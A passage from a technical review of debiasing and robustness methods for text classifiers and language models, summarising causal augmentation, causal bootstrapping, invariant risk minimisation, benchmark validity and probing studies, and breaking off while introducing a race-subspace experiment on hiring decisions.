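Separate experiments tested CoBA's effects on debiasing and robustness. The debiasing benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure how often a language model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, with 50 as the ideal score. After further training on film reviews, BERT scored 58.6 on StereoSet and 59.7 on CrowS-Pairs. When the training included CoBA's examples, it scored 51.4 and 52.0. SentenceDebias, which subtracts estimated gender directions from sentence representations, scored 53.8 and 58.1. CoBA did better than this removal method on both benchmarks, but neither benchmark tests whether a probe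 could still recover gender from the model's representations.

In a robustness test on human-written counterfactual film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 52.3% with ordinary training, 86.1% with AutoCAD, an earlier counterfactual method, and 87.2% with CoBA. Models trained on one collection of reviews were also tested on two others. AugGPT was a useful non-causal comparison because it uses a language model to write additional examples without trying to break spurious correlations. On the first collection, AUROC rose from 63.2% without augmentation to 83.0% with AugGPT and 83.2% with CoBA. On the second, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with AugGPT and 74.0% with CoBA. Most of the gain thus came from more varied text. ReAct, a method aimed only at unfamiliar data, scored higher than CoBA on both collections, though its figures come from an earlier publication.

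### Two gender gaps that need different remedies

Chen and colleagues examined whether methods aimed at statistical fairness also improve causal fairness, and vice versa. Their statistical gap compares how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of women and of men in the same profession, so it measures a violation of separation. Their causal gap measures how much correct identification changes when the gendered words in each person's biography are swapped.

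The causal and statistical gaps can differ, even in a simple word-based classifier. When the researchers set its weights for explicitly gendered words to zero, the causal gap was exactly zero for every profession, because swapping those words no longer changed the classifier's output. The statistical gap remained for most professions because other words still differed between men and women. In the unmodified classifier, the two gaps could have opposite signs. For DJs, the statistical gap was 11.5 points in favour of men and the causal gap was 0.8 points in favour of women.

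They then fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on all 28 professions. The table gives the root mean square of each gap across the professions, in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Undersampling | 94.8% | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Reweighting | 95.3% | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 95.5% | 7.3 | 0.2 |
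| Undersampling and augmentation | 94.7% | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 95.4% | 4.3 | 0.1 |

Augmentation nearly eliminated the causal gap but barely changed the statistical one, where the difference between 7.9 and 7.3 is smaller than the variation between runs. Reweighting reduced both gaps. Adding augmentation to reweighting improved only the causal gap.

On a second task, recognising toxic comments that mention men or women, statistical methods widened the causal gap. With BERT, resampling or reweighting raised the causal gap for toxic comments from 2.3 points to between 4.6 and 5.2. Augmentation lowered it to 0.4 but only reduced the statistical gap from 2.8 points to 2.6. Combining undersampling with augmentation lowered the causal gap to 0.1 and the statistical gap to 1.7.

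None of these figures measures accuracy after the correlation changes, but the statistical gap is more relevant to it than the causal gap. By the same argument as for separation, a statistical gap of zero in every profession keeps accuracy steady when the share of women changes. A causal gap of zero does not guarantee this, because the classifier may still use "sport" or any other word that the swap leaves unchanged. The non-causal method therefore came closer to meeting the condition for robustness on the biographies.

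### Resampling as a substitute for an experiment

Causal bootstrapping draws a new training sample that imitates an experiment. Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, describe a disease that is more common at one hospital, whose X-ray machine also affects how the images look. The hospital, U, is then a confounder. They want the images that we would see if someone could set the diagnosis without regard to the hospital:

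P(x | do(y)) = Σ_u P(x | y, u) · P(u),

where "do" marks an intervention. The images that we actually see for diagnosis y follow the same formula with P(u | y) in place of P(u). To correct this, the method draws each image labelled y with a probability proportional to 1 / P(y | u).

With gender in place of the hospital, a male surgeon gets a weight of 1/0.9 and a female surgeon 1/0.1, so the female surgeon is nine times as likely to enter the new sample. Makar and colleagues' weights, 5 and 0.56, have the same ratio. Causal bootstrapping therefore balances the groups when the data include the confounder.

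It can do more when nobody recorded the confounder, provided that there is a mediator, a measurement through which the diagnosis affects the image. Suppose the mediator is a blood marker, positive in 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. To build the "sick" part of the new sample, the method may draw any patient n, including healthy ones, with weight

P(markerₙ | sick) / P(markerₙ | patient n's own diagnosis).

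A sick patient with a positive marker has a weight of 1, and a healthy patient with a positive marker has 0.95/0.05, or 19. All the images drawn at this step get the label "sick". With these weights, sick and healthy patients contribute in proportion to their numbers in the whole dataset. The "sick" and "healthy" parts of the new sample therefore have the same mix of hospitals, even though the method never used the hospital.

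This works only if the disease affects the image entirely through the marker. Otherwise some images labelled "sick" would lack the signs of disease. Without a recorded confounder or a suitable mediator, the data cannot determine P(x | do(y)), and the algorithm stops without producing a sample.

Gowda and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford. The diagnosis was a partly collapsed lung, and it had a 95% association with the hospital. They simulated the marker. The table shows AUROC on data with no association, data with the association reversed, and data from a third source.

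| Training sample | What it requires | No association | Reversed | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
| Simple upsampling | hospital | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
| Causal bootstrapping | hospital | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| Causal bootstrapping | marker | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.740 |

These are gains in robustness. The causal method did no better than simple upsampling when the hospital was known. It did better in the last row, where upsampling is impossible because the hospital is unknown. The network doesn't need the marker after training. When the researchers instead gave the network the marker as an input, AUROC was higher without an association (0.893) but fell to 0.665 when the association was reversed.

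Inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each example by one over the probability of its attribute given its label, usually needs attribute labels. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) proposes CCR, a method that tries to do without them. CCR first fine-tunes BERT with a penalty on correlation between the features in its last layer. Within each class, it then treats correctly classified examples as the majority group and misclassified ones as the minority, and uses the sizes of these groups to estimate the probabilities. Finally, it freezes the encoder and retrains the head on the weighted examples.

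During retraining, CCR also deletes one feature at a time and compares the model's output with and without it to measure how necessary and sufficient that feature is. Features that score well are called "causal", but the comparison measures only a feature's effect on the model's prediction. A shortcut the model relies on would score well too, so CCR depends on how it weights the training examples to make shortcuts less useful. That weighting is based on the assumption that the first model's errors reveal the minority groups. If the first model also misclassifies unusual or mislabelled examples from the majority, those examples get extra weight too.

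Zhou and Zhu show that the weights of Just Train Twice and a related method are special cases of their formula. They report that CCR performed best on four text datasets among methods without group labels, and sometimes matched methods that had them. This result is again about robustness. The encoder is frozen in the second stage, so any debiasing of the representations must have happened in the first.

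### Relationships that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires training data from several environments, such as hospitals or websites, in which the spurious correlation has different strengths. It looks for a representation on which the same head is the best possible in every environment. The usual approximation minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(f) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, f the model's score and w a multiplier. The penalty is zero only if stretching or shrinking the scores slightly would not lower the loss in any environment.

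Suppose gender matches profession for 99% of people in one set of biographies and 80% in another. Under the logistic loss, the best scores based on gender alone are ±4.6 in the first set and ±1.4 in the second, so no single scale is best for both, and the penalty stays above zero. The score based on duties is right for 80% of people in both sets, so its best values are ±1.4 in each and it has no penalty.

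In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRM's success depends on where a shortcut comes from. They used three text datasets and created shortcuts in three ways: inserting words that depend on the label, inserting words that share a hidden cause with the label, and selecting which examples to keep. They made each shortcut's correlation with the label stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed it in the test data. The table shows test accuracy with ordinary training and with IRM.

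| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews: helpful or not | News: topic | Films: thriller or romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was more accurate in all nine cases, but its accuracy on data like the training set was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. When the two environments were identical, there was no difference for the penalty to detect, so IRM became ordinary training. Even a small difference between them helped, and larger differences generally helped more. In the film task, where the label produces the text, IRM also requires class proportions to stay the same across environments.

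They repeated the test with real biographies, using ten pairs of professions. In one training environment, 99% of people had the usual gender for their profession, compared with 80% in the other and nobody in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for the five pairs of similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because gender is a more useful shortcut when the other words in the biographies are alike. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

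All of these gains in robustness came without any debiasing. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear head, so a probe would recover gender exactly as well after IRM as before. They chose this design to isolate the effect of the training objective, and caution that larger trainable networks may satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

A harder test used actors' names, which a pretrained model already has associations with. The researchers added Morgan Freeman's name mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Accuracy over the whole test set fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A penalty one tenth as strong raised accuracy over the whole set slightly, to 74.5%, but removed much less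 of the names' influence.

Ordinary training was the only baseline, even though the researchers had gender labels, which they used to build the environments for the biographies. With the same labels, they could have fitted a new head to balanced data, which Kirichenko and colleagues found very effective. IRM would have a clearer advantage with naturally occurring environments, because it would not need attribute labels, but the evidence that it helps there is weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a large benchmark of natural shifts in which IRM had no consistent advantage. They also cite a study of natural language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when researchers had built them around a known bias.

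Fine-tuning a language model for a task can make it biased again, a problem that also appeared when Deng and colleagues trained new heads. *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by combining invariant learning with augmentation. It swaps gendered or racial words in the task's sentences and adds similar sentences from outside collections. It then fine-tunes the model on the task loss plus a penalty on the average and variance of the loss across demographic groups. The method assumes that the swapped words don't affect the correct label.

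The main measure was SEAT, which tests whether sentence representations associate one gender more closely with stereotyped ideas such as career or family. A score of zero means no difference. The table shows results for BERT after fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

| Method | Average SEAT score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.29 | 92.7% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.47 | 81.3% |
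| Auto-Debias | 0.38 | 92.1% |
| Sent-Debias | 0.21 | 89.1% |
| FairFil | 0.18 | 91.6% |
| Causal-Debias | 0.11 | 92.9% |

Auto-Debias lowered the score to 0.14 before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.38. Causal-Debias outperformed Sent-Debias, the removal method that Jin and colleagues used as a baseline, on both measures. Counterfactual augmentation alone, applied before fine-tuning, did worst on both, so being causal was not enough to make a method do better.

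The table shows gains in a limited kind of debiasing, because a probe can still recover gender from a representation with a SEAT score of zero. The accuracies come from ordinary test data, so they don't measure how well the models do when the correlation changes. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and found that debiasing worsened most without the outside sentences. Much of the debiasing therefore came from this extra data, while the invariance penalty mainly kept the added sentences from lowering accuracy on the task.

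### Matching an attribute's effect on the label

The methods so far try to make the attribute irrelevant to predictions, which is a mistake if the attribute legitimately affects the label, as negation does in language inference. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) give the example of film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier if the rest of the review is clearly negative, but it helps if the text is ambiguous. They propose estimating how much the feature changes the true label, then training the classifier so that the feature changes its prediction by the same amount.

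Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, in *Causal Effect Regularization*, apply this idea to several attributes at once with a method called AutoACER. It first estimates the effect TEₐ of each attribute a on the label. It then adds a penalty to the task loss for each attribute:

[(f(x) − f(x′)) − TEₐ]²,

where x′ is the input with the attribute changed. An attribute with an estimated effect of zero should leave the prediction unchanged, and an attribute with an effect of 0.3 should change it by 0.3. Nobody has to decide in advance which attributes are spurious.

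The estimate requires overlap, meaning that every kind of text must occur both with and without the attribute. Strong spurious correlations leave little overlap. In one of Bansal and Sharma's experiments with BERT, the error of a standard propensity-based estimator was three times as large at 1% overlap as at 10%. They and Kumar and colleagues therefore use an estimator that learns the weights directly instead of dividing by small probabilities. It usually helps, but the estimates still get worse as the correlation grows. This table shows AutoACER's estimates for spurious attributes whose effect should be zero:

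| Dataset | Attribute matches label or hidden cause: 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, confounder observed | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, confounder unobserved | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, author's race | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

With an estimate of 0.37, the penalty would push a sentiment classifier to change its prediction by 0.37 when the tweet's racial markers change. Kumar and colleagues respond with a theorem about a simpler, linear version of the method. If the representation keeps causal and spurious features separate, the method can work even with wrong estimates, as long as the estimated effects of the causal attributes are sufficiently larger than those of the spurious ones.

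Their experiments measured robustness as the average of accuracy on the majority and minority groups. They measured reliance on the attribute by changing it in the input and recording the change in the predicted probability. On the synthetic text with an unobserved confounder, AutoACER had the highest average accuracy. On the digits and the tweets, it relied least on the attribute, but its average accuracy was similar to that of most other methods, which for the tweets included ordinary training. Relying less on the attribute therefore didn't always make a model more robust. The measure of reliance also favours AutoACER, because AutoACER trains on the same kind of edited inputs. The language model GPT-3 wrote the edited tweets, so if an edit missed some signs of race, the error would go unnoticed in both training and testing.

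Bansal and Sharma's method improved accuracy on minority groups in film reviews and toxic comments, and improved total accuracy compared with ordinary training. However, a feature that the task needs can have an average effect of zero. In the artificial task where the label is the exclusive-or of two features, changing one feature turns half the labels from 0 to 1 and the other half from 1 to 0, so the penalty would push the classifier to ignore that feature. AutoACER also has no guarantee when the label produces the input, the setting where Makar and D'Amour proved theirs.

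### Causal knowledge or extra information?

Each causal method uses information that ordinary training lacks. Augmentation needs lists of words or a language model that can write new examples, causal bootstrapping needs the confounder or a mediator, IRM needs environments, and AutoACER needs attribute labels and edited inputs. When researchers gave a non-causal method similar information, the causal method often had little or no advantage over it. This happened with upsampling on the chest X-rays and with AugGPT on the first collection of reviews.

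Few studies compare causal methods with removing the attribute from the representation. The main experiments on causal bootstrapping, IRM and AutoACER don't include INLP or adversarial removal as a baseline. Chen and colleagues left out the two categories where they place adversarial training and INLP, because an earlier study had found that resampling and reweighting produced better statistical fairness. Sent-Debias provides a direct comparison on stereotype benchmarks, but not on robustness.

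The chest X-ray experiment by Makar and D'Amour comes closest to isolating the value of causal knowledge. Their marginal and reweighted penalties differed only in the weights, which followed from the assumed causal graph, and the reweighted penalty produced a more robust network. Causal knowledge helped by showing which dependence to remove. In the other experiment, where the hospital was unrecorded but a suitable marker was available, causal knowledge made possible a correction that simple balancing could not provide. In both experiments, however, the researchers had arranged the data to fit the graph.

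## How can the two properties be tested separately?

Few experiments measure what a model encodes and how well its accuracy holds up on the same trained models. We can design one around the surgeons and nurses, using the alignment, the share of people whose gender is the usual one for their profession:

1. Build training sets of 1,000 biographies, half surgeons and half nurses, with alignments of 50%, 70%, 90% and 99%. On each, train one model with the debiasing method and one without it.
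2. Freeze each encoder and train probes for gender on new biographies, with equal numbers of male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses and female nurses. Use a linear probe and a more flexible one.
3. Measure the accuracy of each model's predictions as the alignment of the test data falls from 90% through 50% to 10%.
4. Change only the gender in each test biography and count the predictions that change.

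The training set with 50% alignment is a control because gender is useless as a shortcut there. If a method lowers accuracy in this condition, it is destroying information that the task needs. At 99% there are only five female surgeons and five male nurses, so one should repeat the training with different samples. Kumar and colleagues also trained at several alignments. They checked whether removal leaves a clean classifier unchanged, and that check would be easy to add to this design.

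The table shows invented results for five models trained at 90% alignment. Four of the models cover the possible combinations (debiased or not, robust or not), and the fifth is a model whose reliance on gender has reversed.

| Hypothetical model | Linear probe | Flexible probe | Accuracy at 90% | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 10% | Predictions changed by editing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
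| Ordinary training (neither) | 95% | 96% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 35% |
| New head (robust, not debiased) | 95% | 96% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| Full removal (debiased and robust) | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Linear removal with a flexible head (debiased for linear probes, not robust) | 50% | 93% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 35% |
| Over-correction (neither, reversed) | 70% | 72% | 63.5% | 77.5% | 91.5% | 35% |

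The ordinary model is right for 95% of male surgeons and female nurses, but only 60% of female surgeons and male nurses. The over-corrected model is right for 60% of the first group and 95% of the second, as can happen when a method enforces independence on skewed data. Both score 77.5% on the balanced test set, so that score alone can't show whether a model is biased by gender, or in which direction. Counting the predictions that change when gender is swapped doesn't distinguish the models either, unless one also records whether changing a man to a woman makes "surgeon" more or less likely.

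### Why the probe needs balanced data

When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial removal to MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling above 50%, at about the alignment of the data. We would expect this even if removal had worked perfectly, because the features that identify a contradiction also predict negation words in these data. But the probe can also have this accuracy when removal has failed.

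Suppose a representation records each person's profession exactly, along with a number that indicates gender correctly for 80% of the people in every group. If profession matches gender for 90% of the people in the data, it predicts gender better than the number does. The most accurate gender probe therefore follows profession whenever the two disagree, and it is right 90% of the time. Deleting the number would leave its accuracy at 90%. On balanced data, where profession doesn't predict gender, a probe reaches 80% accuracy with the number and 50% without it.

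The probe also has to learn from balanced data. If we trained it at 90% alignment and tested it on a balanced sample, it would still predict gender from profession and be right half the time. The representation would look debiased even though it contains the gender number.

Even on balanced data, pooling the two professions can hide a dependence on gender. For example, a classifier might be right for 95% of men and 60% of women in both professions. It would predict "surgeon" for half the men and half the women, so a probe given only these predictions would do no better than chance at identifying gender. A probe trained on surgeons alone would be right 67.5% of the time. Probing within each profession is therefore worthwhile too.

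A related test, amnesic probing, checks whether a model uses an attribute by erasing it and seeing whether task accuracy drops. Kumar and colleagues point out that this test can give false positives, because INLP can lower the accuracy of a classifier that never used the attribute.

### What accuracy figures leave out

The classifier that does worse on women also has the same average accuracy, 77.5%, at every alignment, because half the people are always women when there are equal numbers of surgeons and nurses. Reporting accuracy separately for all four groups would reveal the lower accuracy on women.

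Measuring accuracy within each group requires a large sample. A test set of 1,000 people at 90% alignment contains 50 female surgeons, and if the model's true accuracy on them is 60%, the measured figure will typically be off by about 7 points. With 1,000 female surgeons, the typical error is about 1.5 points. A tester can collect many people from every group, measure each group's accuracy once, and calculate the average at any alignment by weighting the group accuracies by each group's share of the test set. This works as long as the biographies within each group stay the same. AUROC compares people from different groups, so it has to be calculated separately at each alignment.

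A model can also be equally accurate across groups even though its predictions depend on gender, if the effects cancel out. Editing the gender in each biography and comparing the predictions detects these cases, although swapping pronouns leaves indirect signs of gender, such as sports, unchanged.

### Test sets that add new difficulties

The right kind of edit also depends on whether the task needs the feature being tested. Joshi and colleagues note that we can test an irrelevant feature by changing it and checking that the prediction stays the same. For features that the task needs, such as negation or word overlap, testers keep the feature fixed and change other words until the correct answer changes. However, those words may introduce other difficulties.

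Joshi and colleagues showed this with two tests of whether models rely on word overlap. One used HANS, and the other used high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI, the models' training dataset.

| Model | HANS: follows | HANS: doesn't follow | MultiNLI: follows | MultiNLI: doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

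RoBERTa-large's errors on HANS suggest that it relies heavily on word overlap, but they could also come from unfamiliar grammar. When the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, the model gets nearly half of the HANS pairs wrong, while it gets 93.6% of comparable MultiNLI pairs right. However, HANS requires it to understand passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and the effect of words such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI.

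The MultiNLI pairs, by contrast, may be too easy because they resemble the training data. A model might answer some of them by relying on another shortcut, such as the presence of a negation word. Using both tests at least gives a range of estimates. An improvement on HANS, the measure that Mendelson and Belinkov used for overlap, could also partly reflect better handling of grammar.

### Benchmarks with controlled correlations

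Image generators let researchers choose the correlation exactly. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used one to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. They ran a captioning model on the pictures and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

In the simpler versions of the benchmark, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show all the breeds on one shared background. In the test, each breed appears on a background it didn't have in training, usually another breed's. In the other versions, one pair of breeds shares two backgrounds and the other pair shares two different ones. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test.

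Every method reached 98% to 99% accuracy on new images with the training correlations, so an ordinary test would have found no problem. After the change of backgrounds, accuracy was much lower:

| Training method | ResNet-18, average of six versions | ResNet-50, average of six versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |
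| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% |

CORAL and MMD-AAE both make representations more similar across groups of training data. CORAL matches their means and covariances, while MMD-AAE uses the maximum mean discrepancy and an adversary. MMD-AAE was the best method with the smaller network and no better than ordinary training with the larger one, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. The breeds were equally common throughout, so class imbalance cannot explain the errors.

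These figures measure only robustness. But the instruction used to generate each image specifies its background, so researchers could use the same images to train balanced probes and measure debiasing too.

### When benchmarks disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies from an evaluation of 22 methods. Accuracy on Waterbirds was negatively correlated with accuracy on NICO++, another image benchmark. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

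They propose that a useful benchmark should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank the methods similarly. To compare the problems, they calculate

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)].

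The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot, so the spurious correlation is a main source of difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore measure different things, and a method that does well on the first may do badly on the second.

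ImageNetBG, a benchmark with altered image backgrounds, met none of the three conditions. MultiNLI met the first two, but its agreement with other benchmarks did not depend on how similar their K values were. Rankings of methods by worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI therefore deserve less weight than rankings on Waterbirds or CelebA. For a new problem, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K and choosing methods by their results on the benchmark with the most similar K. This requires good attribute labels, since errors in them make K less reliable.

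### Are benchmark biases realistic?

Kuang and colleagues raise a different objection, that researchers build benchmarks with much stronger and more widespread biases than real datasets have. They measure the magnitude of the bias for each value a of the attribute as

KL(P(Y), P(Y | A = a)),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if knowing the attribute doesn't change the distribution of labels. The prevalence of the bias is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold.

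In the 1,000 biographies, the magnitude is about 0.51 for both genders. With a threshold of 0.1, everyone has a biased attribute value, so the prevalence is 1. The benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues examined also had a prevalence of 1. But the prevalence was only 0.08 in COCO, a collection of photographs where men appear with skateboards more often than women, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending.

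They also show that high prevalence is unusual, because it requires the values of the attribute to be about as common as the labels they go with. If half the people in a dataset are men but only 5% are surgeons, then even if every surgeon is a man, only 10% of the men are surgeons, so being a man is weak evidence of being a surgeon.

Existing methods that work without attribute labels failed on data with these more realistic biases. Most of them train an auxiliary model to learn the shortcut, and Kuang and colleagues found that these methods depend on the shortcut being highly prevalent. This is probably because, when most examples contain no shortcut, the auxiliary model learns real features from them, and training then discourages the main model from using those features. The biographies experiment could test this by adding many professions in which men and women are equally common.

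### Different goals need different tests

Even a realistic benchmark can fail to measure what a method was designed to achieve. Jones and colleagues argue that fairness research mixes three goals: equal rates of predictions or errors across groups, the highest accuracy for every group on test data like the training data, and good performance on unbiased data after training on biased data. Methods for removing attributes from representations were designed to equalise predictions, but researchers often judge them by accuracy.

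A classifier passes a test of equal prediction rates when its representation contains no information about gender, even if the classifier is useless. Removing that information can improve accuracy only on test data that differ from the training data.

One study used 660 training runs to examine eleven combinations of medical image dataset and attribute. It biased the training data by leaving out cases, altering images or giving wrong labels in one group, and always tested on unaltered data. Adversarial removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when the bias came from altered images and the attribute was easy to recognise. It gave little benefit when the bias came from missing cases or wrong labels. Across all three sources of bias, removal did better when the attribute was easier to recognise, and it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups when the attribute was hard to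 recognise. An evaluation of only one source of bias could have led to the conclusion that removal helps or that it doesn't, depending on the source.

Such tests are difficult to run on real data because they need a biased training set and an unbiased test set. Jones and colleagues point out that anyone with an unbiased dataset could train on it instead. Last-layer retraining applies this idea when only a small balanced sample is available. Jones and colleagues added bias artificially, but artificial bias may not capture the complexity of real bias.

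### Finding shortcuts and checking that a model uses them

These tests all require knowing which attribute to examine. *UNMASK* describes a way to find candidates automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes small programs that detect patterns, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. The method then uses statistical tests to check whether each pattern predicts a label in two separate parts of the data, and keeps those that do.

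The next step tests whether a trained classifier relies on each pattern. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a second model checks that the answer hasn't changed. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern then falls reliably and by enough, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.

On MultiNLI, BERT used nine of the ten patterns that reached this stage, and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten. A strong correlation in the data, like a successful probe, therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the pattern. In film reviews and similar texts, BERT used none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. Most of those were sentiment words, which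 predict the label because they express it.

Human reviewers checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can still change other properties of the text, and the editor often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The method also misses shortcuts that a short program can't detect, such as writing style.

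The researchers then used the patterns they had found to compare ways of making the classifiers more robust. On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% with ordinary training to 65.4% with LEACE, which removes the attribute, and to 71.8% with a new head. The new head needed no hand-made group labels, yet it slightly exceeded the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with such labels. On MultiNLI, LEACE lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points without making it more robust. A version of product of experts did improve robustness, raising accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, but it was much less effective than a new head on CivilComments.

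### Do bias scores predict behaviour?

Researchers call scores for the bias inside a model intrinsic and measures of its behaviour in a task extrinsic. A common intrinsic score is WEAT, a test for word embeddings that SEAT extends to sentences. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no reliable relation between such scores and unequal performance in applications, so we can't rely on them to replace tests of behaviour.

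One possible explanation is that the scores measure different things. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) criticises earlier studies for measuring bias with one metric inside the model and another on the task. It used the same metrics for both and found that biases in pretrained language models can carry over to tasks when users prompt the models.

The closest real counterpart to the biographies experiment is *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. It tested probes and predictions on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. One of its measures of behaviour was the correlation between a profession's share of women and the gap between men and women in how often the model identified that profession correctly. Training on a gender-balanced subsample lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression, its probing measure,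 fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. When the researchers trained a new head on the original skewed data, the correlation rose to 0.70.

Across all its models for this task, compression explained only 5% of the variation in that measure before the heads were retrained and 30% afterwards. Probing therefore predicted a new head's behavior better than the existing head's. But the relation depends on the task. When models had to work out which person a pronoun referred to, compression explained 82% of the variation in their performance gap before retraining and 71% afterwards.

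Changing a model's intrinsic bias is a more direct test than comparing scores. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to assign more equal probabilities to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 78% to 53%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment or credit risk. Gaps between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, without a significant change in accuracy.

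Most of the improvements were small. For Llama, the violation of equalized odds fell from 0.300 to 0.280 on the income data but rose from 0.130 to 0.240 on the credit data. The study is evidence that reducing an intrinsic bias can make decisions somewhat fairer, but its test data came from the same sources as its training data, so it doesn't measure robustness.

A test of newer models found that strong associations can have almost no effect on decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight language models to link Chilean surnames to prestigious universities and types of school. The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of high-status associations was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet it scored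 the two sets of applicants almost identically. Across the eight models, the correlation between strength of association and difference in treatment was 0.20.

With so few models, that correlation is very uncertain (95% interval roughly −0.6 to 0.8), but the result for Gemini doesn't depend on the correlation. Abdullah X measured associations by prompting the models, so the study doesn't show what a probe would find in their representations.

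## Does the answer carry over to large language models and reward models?

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers with a few labels and a known attribute. Large language models instead generate text, and reward models score that text during training. Both compute representations, so we can still distinguish what they encode from how they behave, but we need new definitions of the attribute, the label and the changed correlation.

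When a language model screens job applicants, the attribute might be race or gender, and the label is whether the applicant deserves an interview. The correlation between them changes when qualifications are distributed differently across groups. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow dataset, the attribute can be a tone or political slant that runs through the training examples, and the label is the text that completes the task. The correlation changes when a user asks about something else. For a reward model, the input is a question with an answer, the label is which of two answers people preferred, and the attribute can be the answer's length. The correlation changes when the longer answer is worse.

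### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small models invented profiles of applicants for university places and jobs. Each profile listed randomly chosen qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant's race. For each set of qualifications, they compared the model's yes-or-no decisions across four races. Their bias score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two.

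They then searched for a "race subspace" in Google's Gemma 2B. This is a 500-dimensional part of the representation, chosen so that copying it from one applicant to another changes the decision the way swapping their names does. They either replaced this part with its average over applicants or deleted it. The table shows the bias score, with the share of applicants accepted in brackets.

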